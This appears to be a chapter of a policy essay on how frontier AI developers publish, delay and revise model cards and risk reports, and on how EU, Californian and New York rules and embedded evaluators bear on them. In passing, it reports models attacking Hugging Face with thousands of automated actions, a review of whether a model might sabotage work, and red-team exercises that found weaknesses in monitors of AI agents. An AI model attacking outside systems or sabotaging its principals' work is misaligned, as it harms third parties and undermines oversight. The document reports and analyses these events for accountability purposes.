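The FDA can reject a plan with weak limits. The AI Act's rule on planned changes is similar, but vendors of benefits software carry out the original check themselves, without an outside body. A vendor that expects its error rate to vary could therefore write a 6 percent limit into its own documents. The retraining would then stay within the plan, and the 500 extra refusals would not require a new check unless an authority later decided that the limit was unacceptable.

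## 2025 to 2026: how frontier developers publish and revise model reports

The benefits office can write an error limit into its contract, but its vendor may have built the software on a language model from Google, OpenAI or another large developer. The office then depends partly on what that developer publishes about the model. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Within a year, several developers had released important models and published the reports late or not at all.

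### Late and missing cards

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer document in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a promise. They also complained that the short card had no real detail about outside testing.

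Google denied this and told Fortune that a detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model family, when the preview ended. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a release, since the lawmakers wanted the duty to report to begin as soon as the public could use the model. A preview lets ordinary users find mistakes that testers miss, and a report written afterwards can describe a more settled product. But people who try the preview take on its risks without having the report.

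OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 in 2025. It called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Exempting such models saves work where new dangers are unlikely. But a vendor that chose GPT-4.1 for its price or speed would still want to know how often it gives harmful answers.

As of 17 July 2025, xAI had released Grok 4 but no system card for it, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. A year later the company, now doing business as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no card and no safety benchmarks, according to the trade news site Forkast.

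In its card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI states that the test results come from the final deployed version unless the card says otherwise, and promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence". Both statements directly address the problem of outdated documents. Outsiders could partly check the promise by testing the model regularly.

A model card published after release is more useful than a late environmental impact statement for a dam, because customers go on choosing models for months after the release. A card that comes three weeks late can still inform most of them.

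### Edits, addenda and reports by the calendar

In the opening of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google promised additional reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". In the version dated 9 May, Google removed that promise from the opening and added that it might update cards from time to time, for example with new test results.

Readers could tell from the new date that something had changed, but the opening did not list the changes. Only someone who had kept the April version could see that the promise was gone. Google may have had a harmless reason, such as moving the information to another document. A dated list of changes would have shown readers what Google removed and why.

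OpenAI has used addenda, which are closer to the supplements agencies write to an impact statement. When it replaced its GPT-5 models with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The addendum gives new safety results and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which OpenAI describes as "largely the same".

The addendum also covers two new tests, one for users who show signs of psychosis or mania and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI had not required tests for emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update that April, and an earlier addendum explains why it added them. The full account of GPT-5.1 is therefore spread across three documents, and a reader who finds only the original card may not know that the other two exist. But the old results remain available for comparison, and OpenAI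 does not have to rewrite a long document for each version.

Developers publish some documents on a schedule instead of with a product release. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the chance of a catastrophe from its models is low and gives its evidence. METR's *Updates*, the publication list of a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes reviews of Anthropic risk reports from summer 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. The risk reports can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, which may never get a public system card.

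One section of the February report covered automated research. If AI can do most of the work of building better AI, its abilities might grow faster than anyone can make it safe. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how employees used the model, and the questions were rather coarse. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

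METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests and the model's record since release supported it. NEPA lacks this kind of follow-up, in which an outsider checks a prediction against later experience and publishes the result.

The review also led to revision. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report and published separate reviews of the original and the planned changes. It had earlier reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work or the company's (METR, 2026). Readers can compare these outside reviews to see what the developer corrected.

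The August report shows how quickly even a regular report can go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's "July 15th models" was low, but said they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. In between, it evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, before release.

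A warning 16 weeks late can still improve the next report, but it can hardly affect how the company used its models that summer. METR tried a similar method across the industry in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Readers can at least see from the stated dates which month the findings describe.

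### What the rules require

Three sets of rules now cover reporting by frontier developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

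| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | To the EU's AI Office by release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release |
| What requires a new report or an update | Changes that materially undermine the original safety argument; every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | A new or substantially modified model | A new or substantially modified model |
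| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The two American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and apply their fuller duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. In California, such a developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report for each model, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says is due "before, or concurrently with" release. An ordinary system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

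SB 53 does not define a "substantially modified" model. The text of the law, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. California leaves this judgment to the developer, much as Canada leaves it to the department that uses the software. But the developer has to publish its test in advance, so critics can compare the test with what the company did.

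The EU code requires updates in more situations because it ties them to the developer's argument that the model is safe. A developer must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing time have changed the model's abilities enough to undermine that argument. A serious incident can also require an update, as can an advance in testing that makes the old results unreliable. Such advances include better ways to elicit an unchanged model's abilities, which most rules don't cover.

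Suppose a developer releases its most capable model on 1 March 2027. On 1 June, without retraining the model, it adds a tool that lets the model run programs on a user's computer. If the tool undermines the original safety argument, the EU code requires the developer to update its report before European customers get the tool. In California, the developer may not have to publish a new report if its own framework counts only new training as a substantial modification. Even if nothing else changes, the developer will probably need to review the European report by 1 September, six months after release, because it added the tool.

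The public can read the Californian report. The European report goes to the AI Office, and the developer has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A vendor in Madrid may therefore learn more from a report written for California than from the fuller one that its own regulator holds.

Penalties also differ greatly. In California, only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, while a 3 percent penalty would be $15 million.

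SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card six months after SB 53 took effect. If the model was large enough to be covered by the law, or was a substantially modified version of one that was, SpaceXAI had to publish a transparency report by the day of release. The report can have another name, so the missing card does not by itself prove a violation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model may do damage inside the company before then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including an unreleased model that did not yet have a public system card that could have warned the site. KQED reports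 that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours.

In September, after the incident, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Evaluators could see this material and publish their conclusions.

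OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The terms vary:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
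|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on unreleased models |

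Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It will study at least one unreleased model, the kind that attacked Hugging Face, but only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

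Under another restriction, Apollo Research can publish important information that an OpenAI employee tells its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the pilots and hopes they are a step toward fuller access, but judges that they fall short of Altman's promise.

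Anthropic's terms for reviewers had already improved within the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review. They had read only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and after its comments the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

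Under the newer terms, METR saw much more information but also had to withhold much more when it investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what it had to omit. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty.

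A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In the company's reply of 4 December, its head for the UK and Ireland refused to provide the full report because the omitted information could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Her reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of the hidden evidence, and METR reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

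Unlike judges who review an environmental impact statement, these evaluators can look at current evidence and do not have to wait for someone to sue. METR has also tested safeguards already in use. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, its staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times. But the evaluators depend on the companies for access, which at OpenAI lasts for weeks or months, and none of the published terms allow them to stop a release or order a company to correct its card.

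### Subpoenas and a forced withdrawal

Governments can demand information that a company would not share voluntarily. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

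The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need a law about system cards. If a company claims in a card that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, but its own records show otherwise, the agency could treat the card as evidence of deception. This would be an unusually strong check on whether cards match the systems they describe, though it could also encourage companies to disclose less in later cards.

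The Commerce Department acted much faster on 12 June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as part of a de facto licensing system, although a June presidential order had called for a voluntary one.

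Customers lost access for 19 days to models Anthropic had already released. But the department relied on export law, which is not designed for correcting documents. A regulator that wanted accurate cards would need a milder remedy, such as ordering a correction within 30 days.

### Does legal exposure make the reports more guarded?

Critics of the environmental impact statement think the fear of lawsuits made agencies write defensively. AI developers have similar reasons for caution. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so breaking a voluntary promise could now be illegal. For example, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the special safeguards that the company's framework called for on models with a high cybersecurity risk.

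Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in the new model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only in some cases. Whichever side was right, a company lawyer could learn from the dispute that a vaguer framework would have caused less trouble. Agencies learned the same lesson about precise predictions of salmon numbers.

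This is an inference from incentives. None of these disputes has produced direct evidence, such as a draft from which lawyers had deleted a finding or testimony from the people who write the cards. The reasons companies give in public are also different. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to protect confidential information from competitors. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier report and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

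The timing also suggests that the law isn't the main cause. Google's short card for Gemini, OpenAI's decision not to report on GPT-4.1 and the missing card for Grok 4 all came before SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* offers a simpler explanation: companies tend to break safety promises that conflict with a release. A company that wants to launch before a rival has little time to write a report, whether or not lawyers are involved.

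Anthropic's August 2026 report comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of public and private versions, because METR saw both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best guess just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

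The company was less candid about the uncertainty in the public version. A company worried about lawsuits would more likely have kept the qualification, so that regulators would not call the statement misleading. The company may have shortened the wording to protect its image, or someone may have just wanted a clear sentence.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it said that the California law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought stricter duties might also hold back smaller competitors. Whatever its motive, OpenAI apparently did not expect the drawbacks of legal duties to outweigh the benefits.

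SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers could therefore test its effect better than these cases allow by comparing cards for models just above and just below that threshold, from before and after January 2026. They would count the exact error rates, named failures and vague phrases in each card. If cards became vaguer only above the threshold, the law would be a likely cause. But companies do not always publish how much computation they used, so researchers might first need the kind of information that Anthropic withholds.
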